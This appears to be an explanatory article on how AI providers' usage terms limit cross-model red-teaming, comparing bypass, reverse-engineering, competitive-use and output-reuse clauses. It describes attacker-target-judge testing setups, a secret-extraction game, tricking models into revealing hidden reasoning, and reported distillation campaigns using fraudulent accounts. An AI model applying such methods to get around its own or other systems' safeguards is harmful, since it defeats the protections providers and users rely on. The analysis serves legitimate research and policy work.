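# How AI providers' usage terms constrain independent adversarial testing across models

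## What is cross-model adversarial testing, and which contracts govern it?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make an AI model fail or cause harm in order to find and report its flaws. A tester might try to coax a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions or ignoring a rule set by its operator. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Cross-model adversarial testing involves models from more than one provider. A provider is any company that offers access to a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

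Most leading models run only on their providers' or cloud companies' servers, so testers need an account and must accept a contract to open one. A tester who works with three providers accepts at least three contracts.

AI companies attack their own models too, and they know them better than anyone. The argument for outside testing is partly about incentives. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) warns against letting AI companies evaluate themselves, noting that developers cite internal red teaming as evidence of safety but do not release evaluations that others could reproduce. Outside testing also draws on more expertise, since the field has thousands of specialists around the world and no company employs them all. It also allows models to be compared. A hospital that wants to know which of two models leaks more private data needs someone to run the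 same test on both.

Stanford HAI was arguing for legal protection of outside testers in its brief, and its account of company practice dates from February 2025. But many of the companies had themselves promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. Stanford HAI judged that they had kept this promise unevenly.

### Three arrangements

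A harmless game will do as an example. An operator puts a code word, say "marmalade", into a model's hidden instructions and orders the model to keep it secret. The tester tries to get it out. (Whether a contract permits even this depends on its bypass clause, the term that forbids getting around a provider's safeguards.)

In the simplest arrangement, one tester attacks several providers' models. A graduate student sets up the game on an OpenAI model, on Anthropic's Claude and on Google's Gemini, sends each the same fifty tricks, and counts the leaks. All three are target models, meaning the models under test, and no text passes from one company's model to another's.

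A student who wants fifty thousand tricks will not write them by hand, but can use one provider's model to test another's. The student asks the OpenAI model, called the attacker model, to draft the tricks, then sends them to Claude. Gemini, the judge model, reads each of Claude's replies and decides whether it reveals the word, perhaps spelled backward or hidden in a poem. At two points in this process, the output of one company's service becomes the input of another's.

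The tester may also be a developer testing a rival's model. Suppose that engineers at Google open an account with Anthropic and play the game against Claude, to see how Gemini compares. Even if every prompt were identical to the student's, the sender would matter, because providers restrict customers who use a service to build something that competes with it. The arrangements can also overlap. If the engineers have Gemini write the tricks, they are both testing a rival and using one model against another.

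### The documents behind an account

The contract a tester accepts depends on how they access the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual use of ChatGPT. The API comes under a separate contract, the OpenAI Services Agreement, which is limited to APIs, ChatGPT Enterprise and other services for businesses and developers, according to its header as recorded by the document tracker ConductAtlas (2026). Similarly, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual use of the Claude app, while its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover API keys, the credentials that identify a customer's software to the service. According to Anthropic's index of its terms, Claude Code, a programming tool, comes under the consumer terms when a person runs it on an individual subscription and under the commercial terms when they run it through the API.

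Most systematic testing has to go through the API, which puts it under the provider's commercial contract. OpenAI bars consumer users from extracting output by automated means, and Anthropic bars them from using bots or scripts unless they use an API key or have its explicit permission. A tester can type fifty adversarial prompts into a chat window by hand, but running fifty thousand requires automation.

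Customers can accept OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts without signing anything. OpenAI's customers accept its agreement by clicking a button, accepting an order form or using the service. Anthropic's contract takes effect when the customer first consents electronically or first gets access, whichever is earlier.

A tester who accepts a provider's main contract also accepts any other documents that the contract names and makes part of itself, an arrangement called incorporation by reference. The most important of these is the usage policy, the provider's list of forbidden uses. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) pointed out that websites and public-access computers had such lists long before AI. Developers use them to prevent illegal or harmful content and to shield themselves from liability for misuse. Klyman also thought that the lists do some good even where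 nobody enforces them, because most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who use its apps, developers on its API, customers who get Claude through a cloud company or an authorized reseller, and end users of other companies' products that include Claude. It therefore covers a tester who attacks Claude through another company's customer-service bot.

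Anthropic also attaches product-specific terms, the *Service Specific Terms*, which cover matters such as trial features and fine-tuning (further training a model on a customer's own data). Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) similarly requires developers to accept both that document and the company's general API terms. For Gemini Business, Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* names the general terms of service, a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI and a supplement for the product itself.

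Customers who rent a model from a cloud company are subject to the cloud company's terms as well as the developer's. Amazon offers Claude through its Bedrock service, and Google offers it through Vertex AI. Under Anthropic's product-specific terms, these customers must comply with the cloud company's policies, their own agreement with that company, and Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Google's cloud already included the usage policy in March 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). A student who attacks Claude through Vertex AI must therefore consider a contract with Google, even though the test involves no Google model. Outsiders cannot always see all the terms, because developers often negotiate custom contracts with their cloud partners. Klyman found it unclear how far those contracts alter the published usage policies.

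### One API key

Take a researcher in Boston who buys API credit on OpenAI's website. The company's OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists 38 documents, from a cookie policy to a UK tax strategy, and most of them have nothing to do with her. The ones that do come in a fixed order. OpenAI set it out in the May 2025 edition of the Services Agreement, and OpenAI kept it unchanged in the edition it prepared for US government customers in 2026. If the documents conflict, the higher one wins:

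1. The order form. For a large customer this is a document that both sides sign. For the researcher in Boston it is the web page where she bought the service.
2. The service-specific terms, which OpenAI last updated on November 13, 2026. They also oblige API customers to follow the technical documentation, so the manual becomes binding too.
3. The Services Agreement itself. The standard edition took effect on January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas still found that date on it in October.
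4. The remaining policies: the usage policies and a policy on sharing and publication.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the main agreement wherever the two conflict, which confirms that they rank second in the order of precedence. Anthropic's product-specific terms likewise take precedence over its main contract for the products they cover.

The usage policies still matter even though they rank last. The ranking applies only when documents conflict, so if the usage policies forbid something that the higher documents do not mention, the prohibition stands. In the body of OpenAI's agreement, customers also promise not to use the service in violation of its policies.

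Because the order form outranks the other documents, a research exception that both sides wrote into it should prevail over a prohibition in any of them. But a researcher cannot add an exception without the company's consent. If her university sent a purchase order with its own conditions, those conditions would have no effect under the agreement with OpenAI. Someone who buys credit on a web page gets the standard terms, though some customers get different ones. OpenAI dropped compulsory arbitration for the US government, and Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its use restrictions for certain government customers.

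The governing law also depends on where the account holder is. California law governs the Boston researcher's agreement with OpenAI, but Irish law would govern the agreement of a co-author in London with a separate account. Anthropic divides its customers in the same way.

### Why the constraints add up

Each of these contracts binds the tester to one company only. If Anthropic gives permission for an attack on Claude, the student is still bound by every promise made to OpenAI, and the reverse holds as well. So a study that uses three providers has to satisfy three contracts, and it has to do so at each step. The game with an attacker, a target and a judge looks like this:

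| Step | What happens to the text | Contracts to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI model drafts the tricks | The student's request goes to OpenAI | OpenAI's |
| The student sends the tricks to Claude | OpenAI's output becomes Anthropic's input | OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
| Gemini judges Claude's replies | Anthropic's output becomes Google's input | Anthropic's and Google's |
| The student trains a small judge model on the results | Output from all three goes into training data | All three |

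Where two contracts cover the same step, the student has to follow the stricter clause, because a permission in one does not cancel a prohibition in the other. The student can drop the provider with the strictest terms, but then the study no longer covers all the models the student planned to compare.

When a test needs permission from every provider involved, approval becomes less likely as the number of providers grows. If each provider granted half of the requests it received and decided independently, three providers would all agree to one request in eight, and five to one in thirty-two. Real decisions are surely not independent, since a well-known laboratory will tend to get permission from every provider and an unknown student from none. Even so, each added provider is another chance of a refusal.

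One provider's terms can also cover attacks on another provider's model. Anthropic forbids customers from using its products to circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms. On a plain reading, a student who has Claude write jailbreaks for Gemini without Google's permission could breach Google's terms by attacking Gemini and Anthropic's by using Claude to prepare the attack. If the student wrote every jailbreak by hand, the attack on Gemini would not breach this Anthropic rule.

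The last row of the table relates to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities. Companies can use distillation to copy a competitor cheaply, so providers limit what customers may do with outputs. A student who trains a small judge model on Claude's replies is also training a model on another model's outputs, even though the student doesn't plan to copy a competitor.

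Using an open-weight model as the attacker can avoid some of these restrictions. Developers of such models publish the parameters, the numbers set during training, so a student with suitable hardware can download and run the model without an account with the developer. The student may still have to follow a license. Klyman's 2024 survey covered thirty developers with usage policies. Twelve released the weights of their main models openly, and some, including Meta, wrote restrictions on use into the license. Others use standard licenses such as Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions. If the student runs a model with that kind of license on their own machine, the first row of the table no longer applies and the second requires only Anthropic's consent. If the student rents the same model from a hosting company, that company's terms apply instead.

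The contracts can also change during a study. Changes to Anthropic's commercial terms can take effect thirty days after it posts them, or sooner if the law requires it. Under the May 2025 wording, OpenAI gives at least thirty days' notice of changes it considers material, except those required by law, and treats continued use as acceptance. A student who collects data from three providers over six months may well finish under different terms from those at the start, and has to check each provider's terms again before collecting more.

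## What do the terms say about jailbreaking and probing a model? 

The bypass clause rules out jailbreaks, but testers also have to watch for the reverse-engineering clause, which forbids working out what is inside the service. Some providers extend this clause to model extraction, which means querying a model systematically enough to infer its parameters or build a working copy.

### Two surveys of the terms

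Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They first listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive. They then checked the other four companies' documents against that list, added anything Anthropic lacked, and sorted the result into fifteen categories. Anthropic had rules in all fifteen, OpenAI in thirteen, Google in ten, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. All five companies had rules on illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and "platform abuse". The platform abuse rules matter to testers because they often prohibited breaching guardrails.

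These counts measure how many subjects a company's terms mention, not how strict the terms are. The categories also came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies, so those two companies were bound to score well. Davidson and colleagues concluded that research into breaching guardrails "would be prohibited despite its importance". That conclusion is too broad for Anthropic and Google, whose terms now allow testing that the company has approved.

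*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of six AI services explicitly prohibited jailbreaking and reverse engineering, the exception being Google's Gemini. The other five were Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat. The researchers took the position of a consumer in the European Union and read 21 documents that governed the services on November 6, 2025. Two people separately checked each service's terms against a list of 59 questions. In 86 cases one of them had missed something or their answers differed, and they settled these with a colleague used to legal documents.

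The exception for Google is doubtful. The paper's table of results shows that all six services prohibit reverse engineering, and Google's general terms of service, as ConductAtlas records them, forbid "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside Google's safety and bug testing programs. (Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page.) The list of 59 questions included one on reverse engineering but none specifically on jailbreaking, so the paper is better evidence about reverse engineering, including for Mistral and DeepSeek.

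Pandit and colleagues also found an unusual clause in Mistral's terms that prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI laws required them to. Before telling a regulator about a dangerous flaw in Le Chat, a tester would have had to check that the law required the report. Mistral changed some of its terms or policies after the study ended, so the clause may be gone.

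### Where each provider puts its rule

Google spreads its rules over several documents, and Davidson and colleagues had trouble working out which applied to Gemini. Besides the two sets of API terms, developers have to follow Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The Gemini API terms let customers lower some safety settings where their use requires it. A tester who lowers a filter setting with Google's own control has not bypassed the filter, although Google may review the application.

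xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used to put its prohibitions in the contracts themselves. An earlier edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses forbade reverse engineering, and an earlier edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* for consumers also forbade "distilling" and "manipulating" the service. The company now contracts as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. In the editions of October 27, 2026, the sections on restrictions refer customers to a separate Acceptable Use Policy instead.

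SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses incorporate that policy and any updates to it, so SpaceXSI can change its rule on jailbreaking without changing the contract. Businesses must also hold their own users to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as these do. A tester who attacks a shop's Grok-based chatbot can therefore expect the shop's terms to be as strict as SpaceXSI's. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers also forbid helping others violate the policy, which could apply to an account holder who shares a forbidden jailbreak without running it.

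People who use Grok inside the social network X accept X's terms instead, which X revised in January 2026. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reported that "misuse" now includes attempts to bypass the platform's controls through jailbreaking, prompt injection or "prompt engineering". The 2024 list of misuse had no such wording. Prompt engineering normally means wording a request well, and the clause covers it only when it is used to bypass the controls. But a tester who repeatedly rephrases a question to get a better answer might not know when this becomes misuse.

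A tester who reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock is still bound by Anthropic's usage policy. The policy's exception for authorized testing requires permission from Anthropic, so permission from Amazon would not be enough.

| Terms | Date of the version | Rule on bypassing and reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | Wording of May 2025; current edition January 1, 2026 | No bypassing of safety mitigations; no reverse engineering or model extraction |
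| OpenAI, ChatGPT | January 1, 2026 | Almost the same ban on bypassing; no attempting reverse engineering or helping others do it |
| Anthropic, usage policy | November 12, 2026 | No intentional bypassing without prior authorization |
| Google, Gemini API | Wording of May 14, 2024; revised since | No attempts to bypass protective measures, or to extract or replicate models |
| Google, generative AI policy | December 17, 2024 | No content that helps circumvent safety filters |
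| Google's general terms, in ConductAtlas's record | Record undated | No jailbreaking or adversarial prompting outside Google's testing programs |
| SpaceXSI, Grok app and API | October 27, 2026 | Restrictions sections refer to the Acceptable Use Policy |
| X's terms for Grok on X, in CryptoSlate's report | January 2026 | No attempts to bypass controls, including by jailbreaking |
| Mistral's terms for Le Chat, in Pandit and colleagues' reading | May 27, 2025 | No jailbreaking or reverse engineering |
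| DeepSeek's terms, in Pandit and colleagues' reading | April 28, 2025 | No jailbreaking or reverse engineering |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | November 12, 2026, for Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's rule, plus Amazon's own terms |

### Two clauses, word by word

Anthropic forbids users to "intentionally bypass or interfere with" the capabilities, restrictions or guardrails in its products "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its two examples are getting around the sign-up or login process and "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)".

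Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, customers promise not to interfere with or disrupt the service, which includes not trying to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services". In a separate clause, they promise not to reverse engineer any part of the service, which the agreement defines to include model extraction and any attempt to discover the service's "underlying components". OpenAI's consumer terms of January 2026 have nearly the same sentence on bypassing.

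OpenAI's bypass clause doesn't mention intent or authorization. Read literally, it covers a customer who bypasses a filter by accident. A tester with OpenAI's approval would want that approval written into an order form, because the order form takes precedence over the agreement.

If the student sends fifty jailbreaks to Claude and to an OpenAI model and every one fails, the student has bypassed nothing. On its wording, OpenAI's bypass clause therefore does not apply unless the volume of requests disrupts the service. OpenAI's reverse-engineering clause does cover attempts, so a failed effort to discover the model's components would still be a breach. Anthropic's clause is less clear. "Bypass" suggests success, but a tester has finished "instructing the model" once the prompt is sent, so the clause probably covers a failed jailbreak that asked for something harmful. Google's terms are clearer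 because they forbid customers even to attempt to bypass its protective measures.

A harmless test is less likely to breach the terms, but it still could. In the code-word game, the student wrote the rule that the model should keep "marmalade" secret. That rule is not one of OpenAI's safety mitigations, and the word is not a harmful output, so the better reading is that neither company's clause applies. Someone could object that Claude's trained ability to keep an operator's secrets is one of the "capabilities" that Anthropic protects. The student has a weaker case if they use a jailbreak that switches off the model's safeguards generally, even if they then ask only for a cake recipe, because OpenAI's clause does not mention harm and Anthropic's mentions harmful outputs only as an example.

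Researchers also use refusal benchmarks, which are fixed lists of dangerous requests. They send the requests to a model directly, without a jailbreak, and count how many it refuses. This doesn't bypass any safeguards, so OpenAI's bypass clause seems not to apply, even when the model answers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) also forbid using its services to develop weapons, but counting refusals is not weapons development.

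The same researcher faces more risk with Claude, because a plain request for a bomb recipe is literally an instruction to produce harmful output. Anthropic separately forbids "soliciting methods" of suicide or self-harm, which a benchmark might well do, with no exception for authorized research. Under the policy, however, encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

The rule for Google's Gemini app comes closest to forbidding such benchmarks outright. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Gemini · Gemini Apps Terms of Service*, users must not try to generate content that Google's safety measures would otherwise prevent. A researcher running such a benchmark does this with almost every item on the list.

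Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers may hide some or all of it. A tester who suspects a model of deception has good reason to want to read it. Asking the model how it reached its answer doesn't bypass any restriction, but tricking it into printing the hidden text is riskier. OpenAI forbids extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", and hidden reasoning fits that description better than it fits "underlying components". With Claude, the tester would arguably be bypassing a restriction, even if the text was harmless.

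Anthropic's policy also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This rule could apply to a tester who tries to wear Claude down with hours of insults. A tester with a research purpose could argue that the abuse isn't "needless", but the word leaves unclear how much abuse an experiment needs.

### Why the clauses cover well-meaning testers

The practical case for a broad ban is that a provider can't tell a graduate student's attack from a criminal's. Both can paste the same published jailbreak into the same model. The provider sees the text, the account and the number of requests, but not what the sender will do with the answer. If the terms made an exception for good intentions, any attacker could claim it.

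Google's account of how it detects misuse fits this reasoning. A help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, including attempts to circumvent safety protections, for example through prompt injection. The page doesn't mention separate treatment for researchers.

Testing can also produce dangerous output. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for making a nerve agent, the provider no longer controls those instructions, and even an honest tester could store them insecurely or publish too much.

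These are good reasons to check who testers are before they start, but weaker reasons to forbid everyone else's tests, especially tests that could not produce anything harmful. Anthropic runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which approved users may get adjusted safeguards. Google may make exceptions to its generative AI policy for scientific or educational reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. But the policy does not explain how to apply for an exception, and a tester cannot safely assume that Google would grant one after the test.

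Davidson and colleagues would prefer the terms themselves to permit research. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modeled on academic licenses for software and datasets, that would allow genuine research under ethical oversight.

### When one model attacks another

Anthropic's policy lists actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" among fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices. This is the most important clause for a test that uses Claude as the attacker, and unlike the ban on jailbreaking Claude, it has no exception for authorized work.

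Suppose Google gives the student written permission to attack Gemini, and the student wants Claude to write the jailbreaks. The word "terms" should no longer be a problem, since the student isn't breaking or evading Google's terms. But the word "guardrails" still is, because the clause covers guardrails *or* terms and the student still intends to get past Gemini's safeguards.

The student can argue that testing a guardrail with its owner's agreement does not "circumvent" it. The heading also supports this argument, because such testing is neither fraudulent nor predatory.

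The case against the student comes from the rest of the policy. Anthropic included an authorization exception in its rules on jailbreaking Claude and on training models with its outputs, but not in its clause on other platforms. Its section on computer security allows security research authorized by the system's owner, which fits the student's situation. But that exception begins with the words "This section does not prohibit", and the clause on other platforms is in another section.

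The student's reading is more sensible, since the other would forbid harmless tests that the target's owner wants. But Google cannot waive a promise the student made to Anthropic, and Anthropic can restrict an account if it suspects a violation. A careful student would get Anthropic's written agreement as well. The student certainly needs it if Claude refuses to write the jailbreaks and has to be tricked into helping, because that means bypassing Claude's own guardrails.

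The clause matters less when Claude has another role. If Claude is only the judge, it reads Gemini's replies after the attack is over, and scoring them seems unlikely to circumvent anything. If Claude is the target, the clause on jailbreaking Claude applies instead. If Claude attacks an open-weight model on the student's own computer, no other company's platform or service is involved, though the model's license may still restrict the test.

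Using Gemini as the attacker raises a similar problem. Google forbids generating content that helps circumvent safety filters, under a heading that covers "others' or Google's services". Jailbreaks that Gemini writes for Claude fit that description, although Google may make an exception for scientific work that might cover them.

OpenAI's bypass clause covers only its own services, and its services agreement has no express rule against attacking another company's guardrails. The agreement does forbid using the services in a way that violates third parties' rights, and Anthropic could argue that these include its contractual rights. Still, a student who uses an OpenAI model to attack Claude with Anthropic's permission faces fewer contractual obstacles than one who uses Claude to attack an OpenAI model with OpenAI's permission.

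## What do the terms say about competing products and reuse of outputs?

The student finishes the code-word game with a file of fifty thousand prompts, replies and scores. Two more kinds of clause limit what the student may do with it. A competitive-use clause forbids using a service, or its outputs, to build something that competes with the provider. An output-reuse clause limits what a customer may do with outputs, especially training other models on them.

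These clauses bind the student even if they own the file. OpenAI and Anthropic both give API customers whatever rights they themselves have in the outputs, but customers also promise not to use the outputs in certain ways. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, makes its transfer of rights "subject to Customer's compliance" with its terms, so it could argue that a student who got the replies through a forbidden jailbreak doesn't own them.

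### What counts as competing

OpenAI's May 2025 terms forbid API customers to use output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". OpenAI kept this wording in the edition for US government customers approved on April 30, 2026. The clause covers only outputs and only AI models, but "develop" is broad. Engineers who ask an OpenAI model to debug the training code for a rival chatbot are using its output to develop a competing model, even if the chatbot is never trained on that output.

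Anthropic's commercial terms restrict access to the service, regardless of how the outputs are used. Customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models. They also may not attempt to do this or support anyone else's attempt. The clause is broader than OpenAI's because it covers products that are not AI models. Anthropic relied on its terms when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025.

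Google forbids developers to use the Gemini API to develop models that compete with the service, and gives the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, its workbench for developers, as examples of the service. OpenAI's clause is broader in one respect, because it covers models that compete with anything OpenAI sells, including products it launches later.

Grok's separate Acceptable Use Policy has replaced the earlier ban on "distilling", so customers who want to train a model on Grok's replies have to check that policy.

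Neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's commercial terms define "compete". The missing definition hardly matters for a company that makes chatbots, but much more for one that makes safety products.

### A company that sells a filter and an attack tool

Suppose a small company sells two products. One is a safety filter, a model that reads each message sent to a chatbot and blocks the dangerous ones. The other is a red-teaming tool that writes jailbreaks and sends them to the customer's own chatbot.

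OpenAI's clause would probably cover the filter if the company trained it on OpenAI's outputs, because OpenAI offers API customers a moderation model that does a similar job. The clause is less likely to cover the red-teaming tool. If the tool just calls the OpenAI API whenever it needs a new jailbreak, the company hasn't developed a model. If the company instead trains its own attacker model on jailbreaks that an OpenAI model wrote, the answer depends on whether a model that only writes attacks competes with a general assistant. Most buyers would not treat one as a substitute for the other, but OpenAI could point out that both are language models that write text on request.

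With Claude, the company could be in breach without training anything, just by having Claude write the filter's software, if the filter competes with something Anthropic sells. A filter that customers add to Claude looks more like a complement than a competitor, but some customers might buy it to safely use a cheaper model instead of Claude. Anthropic says in its usage policy that the policy's prohibitions do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". That helps the company only with the policy, because the competitive-use clause is in the commercial terms.

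The ban on supporting others also creates a difficulty for firms that sell model testing. Suppose Google hires a firm to attack the next Gemini before its release, and the firm has Claude write the attacks. Gemini competes with Claude, and finding Gemini's flaws helps Google finish it. On a literal reading, the firm is supporting a third party's attempt to build a competing product, even though the firm itself competes with nobody. The firm could reply that testing a product isn't building it, which is a reasonable argument for an audit of a model already on sale but a weaker one if Google will use the results to retrain the model. An academic who publishes the same attacks without working for Google has a better case, because publishing results is not naturally described as supporting one particular reader.

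Google's clause is the least likely to affect this company, because a filter does not do most of what the Gemini API does. Some doubt remains because a customer can also instruct Gemini to act as a filter.

### OpenAI's exception for classifiers

OpenAI allows some training on its outputs under what it calls a "Permitted Exception". A similar exception was already in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). In the May 2025 agreement it has two parts:

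- Customers may develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they do not distribute those models or make them commercially available to third parties.
- Customers may fine-tune or customize the models that OpenAI itself provides for that purpose.

A judge model that reads a reply and answers "leaked" or "did not leak" fits the first part. It is less clear whether a judge that also writes a page of criticism fits, since its main purpose might still be to classify, but it could also serve as a general critic. An attacker model does not fit, because it writes new text.

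The first part lapses if the student posts the judge online, even for free, because the condition covers distribution, not only sale. It may also lapse if the student sends the judge to a co-author at another university, who is a third party unless the two work under the same account. Other researchers cannot fully check a study without running the judge that produced its scores.

A judge that loses the exception falls back under the general ban, so it breaches the terms only if it competes with OpenAI. A judge that can only detect the word "marmalade" competes with no product, so the student could probably publish it. A general-purpose guard classifier, which screens prompts or replies for harmful content, is much closer to OpenAI's moderation model. Its makers would take a real risk by releasing it, and that risk would increase with how well it worked.

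The exception makes commercial sense because a classifier that is used only inside one organization takes few customers away from OpenAI. But it also gives a university with a good guard classifier a contractual reason not to share it.

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid people to use ChatGPT output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and they make no exception for classifiers.

### Anthropic's rule covers every model

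Anthropic's usage policy forbids users from using outputs "to train an AI model" without its prior authorization. This rule applies alongside the competitive-use clause in the commercial terms, and it covers even models that don't compete with Claude and are never sold or shared. A judge model that OpenAI would allow under its exception therefore needs Anthropic's permission if its training data includes Claude's replies.

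The policy gives "model scraping" and "model distillation" as examples, but these do not limit the rule, and "an AI model" is hard to read as "a large AI model". The student might argue that the examples show what the rule is for, and that teaching a small classifier to spot a code word copies nothing of value from Claude, which is a fair point about the rule's purpose.

The rule covers training on the outputs but leaves room for some other uses. The student can ask another model to score Claude's replies, because prompting a model does not change its parameters. An attacker model can also read its own failed attempts and try again within one conversation. Many automated attacks work this way and need no training.

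A training set can also exclude Claude's outputs. Suppose the student writes the prompts by hand, personally notes which ones got Claude to say the word, and trains a guard classifier only on the prompts and notes. This seems to fall outside the rule because the prompts belong to the student and the notes record the student's own observations, though Anthropic could object that each note depends on a reply from Claude. If Claude did the scoring, the scores are outputs and the student needs authorization.

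### What a tester may do with the results

The table shows how these clauses apply to the usual products of adversarial testing, assuming the terms allowed the test itself, the tester used the API, and all the outputs came from the provider named at the top of the column. "Doubtful" means that the answer depends on what counts as competing.

| Product of the test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
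| Published set of attack prompts and replies | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Judge that follows instructions, with no training | Permitted | Permitted, unless it helps build a competing product | Permitted |
| Trained judge that only classifies, kept in-house | Permitted under the exception | Forbidden without authorization | Permitted |
| Trained attacker model | Doubtful | Forbidden without authorization | Doubtful |
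| Guard classifier, released free | Doubtful | Forbidden without authorization | Doubtful |
| Guard classifier, sold | Probably forbidden | Forbidden without authorization | Doubtful |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned to resist the attacks | Doubtful | Forbidden without authorization | Doubtful |

The last row changes if the student fine-tunes an OpenAI model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the second part of the exception permits. The improved defence then stays on OpenAI's servers, and other companies cannot use it.

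A guard classifier requires Anthropic's authorization for the whole model even if only one-tenth of its training data came from Claude. Researchers who keep each provider's outputs in separate files can at least remove one provider's outputs and retrain.

Someone who downloads the student's published dataset of replies may never have accepted OpenAI's contract. Even if they have, OpenAI defines output as the response to the customer's own input, and the downloader sent no input. A rival company could therefore train on the replies without obviously breaching OpenAI's clause. The student would face more risk under Anthropic's terms if the dataset was made for a rival, because those terms ban helping others build competing products.

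Researchers have sometimes passed the restriction on to their readers. In March 2023 a Stanford team released Alpaca, a small chatbot trained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. The team published the training data but prohibited commercial use, citing OpenAI's ban on competing models as one reason. Prohibiting commercial use doesn't fully solve the problem, because OpenAI's clause has no exception for noncommercial models. Researchers still have to rely on the argument that an academic demonstration doesn't compete with anything.

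### The campaigns behind the clauses

Providers include these clauses mainly because other companies are training on their outputs on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

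Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

That month, OpenAI similarly told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models and those of other leading companies, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The memo also mentioned university research laboratories among those using OpenAI's models in ways that would help create competitors.

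By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That operation targeted Claude's reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a campaign with the same aim. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models to obtain the hidden reasoning, without breaking into anything.

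The US government supports the accusations. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six companies and lists Claude, Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's models among the targets. The advisory isn't reliable in every detail, since it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later. Anthropic's evidence for its own figures is mostly internal, such as IP addresses and details of the requests, although it says that industry partners saw the same actors on their platforms in some cases. Still, several companies and three agencies describe the same practice, so there is little reason to doubt that it is widespread.

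Providers object to copying partly because a competitor that copies a model's abilities avoids much of the cost of developing them. They also object on safety grounds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that companies have released distilled models with strong abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but without matching safeguards. Neither argument clearly explains why the rule has to cover a classifier that detects "marmalade".

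Anthropic's ban on training any model mostly affects customers who read the terms and intend to follow them. The February campaigns would have breached a narrower ban on training competing models just as clearly, and the people behind them were using false identities anyway. Anthropic could argue that the broader ban spares it from having to prove what a customer built, since a customer who says the replies are for a small judge model can later use them to train a chatbot. But OpenAI faces the same campaigns and still permits private classifiers, which suggests that a provider can tolerate an exception.

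Technical defenses seem to have achieved more against distillation than the terms have. Anthropic said in October that early evidence showed distillers could collect about 90 to 99 percent less data. The clauses still give a provider contractual grounds for closing an account.

### Why a safety test can look like distillation

According to Anthropic, the hallmarks of distillation are large volumes of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training. A request that may look harmless on its own no longer looks harmless when it is sent in tens of thousands of variations. The student's fifty thousand tricks are also variations on one request, all aimed at a single ability.

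Volume alone does not distinguish the student's experiment from a campaign like DeepSeek's. The fraudulent accounts in the February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, so the student's one account would send about 75 times as many. DeepSeek's entire campaign was only about three times the size of the student's experiment.

The resemblance is closer when Claude is the judge. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a written rubric to produce rewards for training its own model. A safety researcher who asks Claude to score fifty thousand replies from Gemini sends almost the same kind of request. The difference is how the scores are used afterward, which Anthropic cannot see.

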